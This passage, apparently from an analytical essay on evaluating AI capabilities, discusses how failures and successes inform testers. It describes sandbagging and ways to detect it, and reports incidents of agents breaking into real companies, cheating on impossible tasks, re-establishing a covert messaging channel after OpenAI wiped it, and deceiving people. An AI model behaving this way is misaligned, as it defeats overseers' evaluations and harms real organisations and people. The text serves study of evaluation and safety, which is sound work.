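After 300 failures, the upper bound on the model's success rate when it tries is 1% if it tried in every run, but 20% if it tried in only one run out of twenty. If it never tried, the failures show nothing about what it can do.

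Successes are stronger evidence than failures, because a model can deliberately fail at something it is able to do but can't succeed at will at something beyond its ability. Testers therefore need to know what a model was trying to do before they conclude anything from its failures, while a success shows that something worked, whatever the aim.

Testers can sometimes detect sandbagging from a score well below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and the chance of getting five or fewer is less than one in a million. A model that scores this low probably identified many of the right answers and avoided them. This check would miss a model that aimed for 25. Testers can also compare results with and without a reason to fail, as in the mathematics study, but this works only if they know which reasons affect the model's behaviour.

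In one study, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. This shows that the model can underperform, but not that it would do so without being told.

### Would it happen again?

The argument for counting an unintended harm as evidence of capability is that the mistake doesn't change what the agent was able to do. Hamlet was wrong about who was behind the curtain, but he showed that he could kill a man through it. Similarly, the models' false belief that they were in a simulation had no effect on whether their techniques worked. Someone who wanted to break into those companies could direct a model at them, and the model wouldn't need to intend the harm itself.

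For Anthropic's models, this argument is sound but doesn't establish much, because the models used only basic techniques. The Hugging Face attack was more sophisticated, but hundreds of agents carried it out and shared their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability couldn't have reached. The attack is therefore better evidence of what such a group can do than of what one copy of a model can do.

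A sceptic could reply that an outcome nobody aimed at may never recur. Mythos 5 got into the security company because the company's scanner happened to install the model's software. The model hadn't planned this, so one could call the break-in lucky.

The comparison is imperfect because the scanner routinely installed new software, so the same thing could easily happen again if a model published similar software. Opus 4.7's mistake did recur, in four separate runs of the same challenge. An accident can repeat when its cause is stable, and a badly configured test can be as stable a cause as an intention.

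The sceptic is right that intention affects what happens when circumstances change. If the scanner had been better protected, Mythos 5 wouldn't have looked for another way into the security company, because it had no interest in the company. Giving the fictional company a different name would probably have prevented the break-ins by Opus 4.7. By contrast, an agent that aims at a result is more likely to find a way around an obstacle. OpenAI's agents had been misusing an internal system to exchange messages. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of that system, which erased everything on it. Less than a day after new runs began, other agents had found a way to use it for messages again.

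Agents also adapt when their aim is authorised. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra formed and tested their own hypotheses and adjusted to unfamiliar problems on AISI's hardened network, where both succeeded in every completed run.

An agent's aim can be temporary, though. Many agents looked for ways to cheat because their ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and the same models might have behaved well on solvable ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If they did, it could reappear on other tasks. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the role of training.

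How much weight intention deserves therefore depends on the threat model. OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra must cover both misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model itself. In misuse, the person supplies the aim, so a break-in counts as evidence of capability even if the model took it for an exercise. For unauthorised action, a developer also needs to know how often the model would attempt a break-in on its own, and in what circumstances. Failed attempts are evidence of that too. According to AISI, none of the unsanctioned attacks in its own July incident succeeded, but the agents had still tried to deceive real people.
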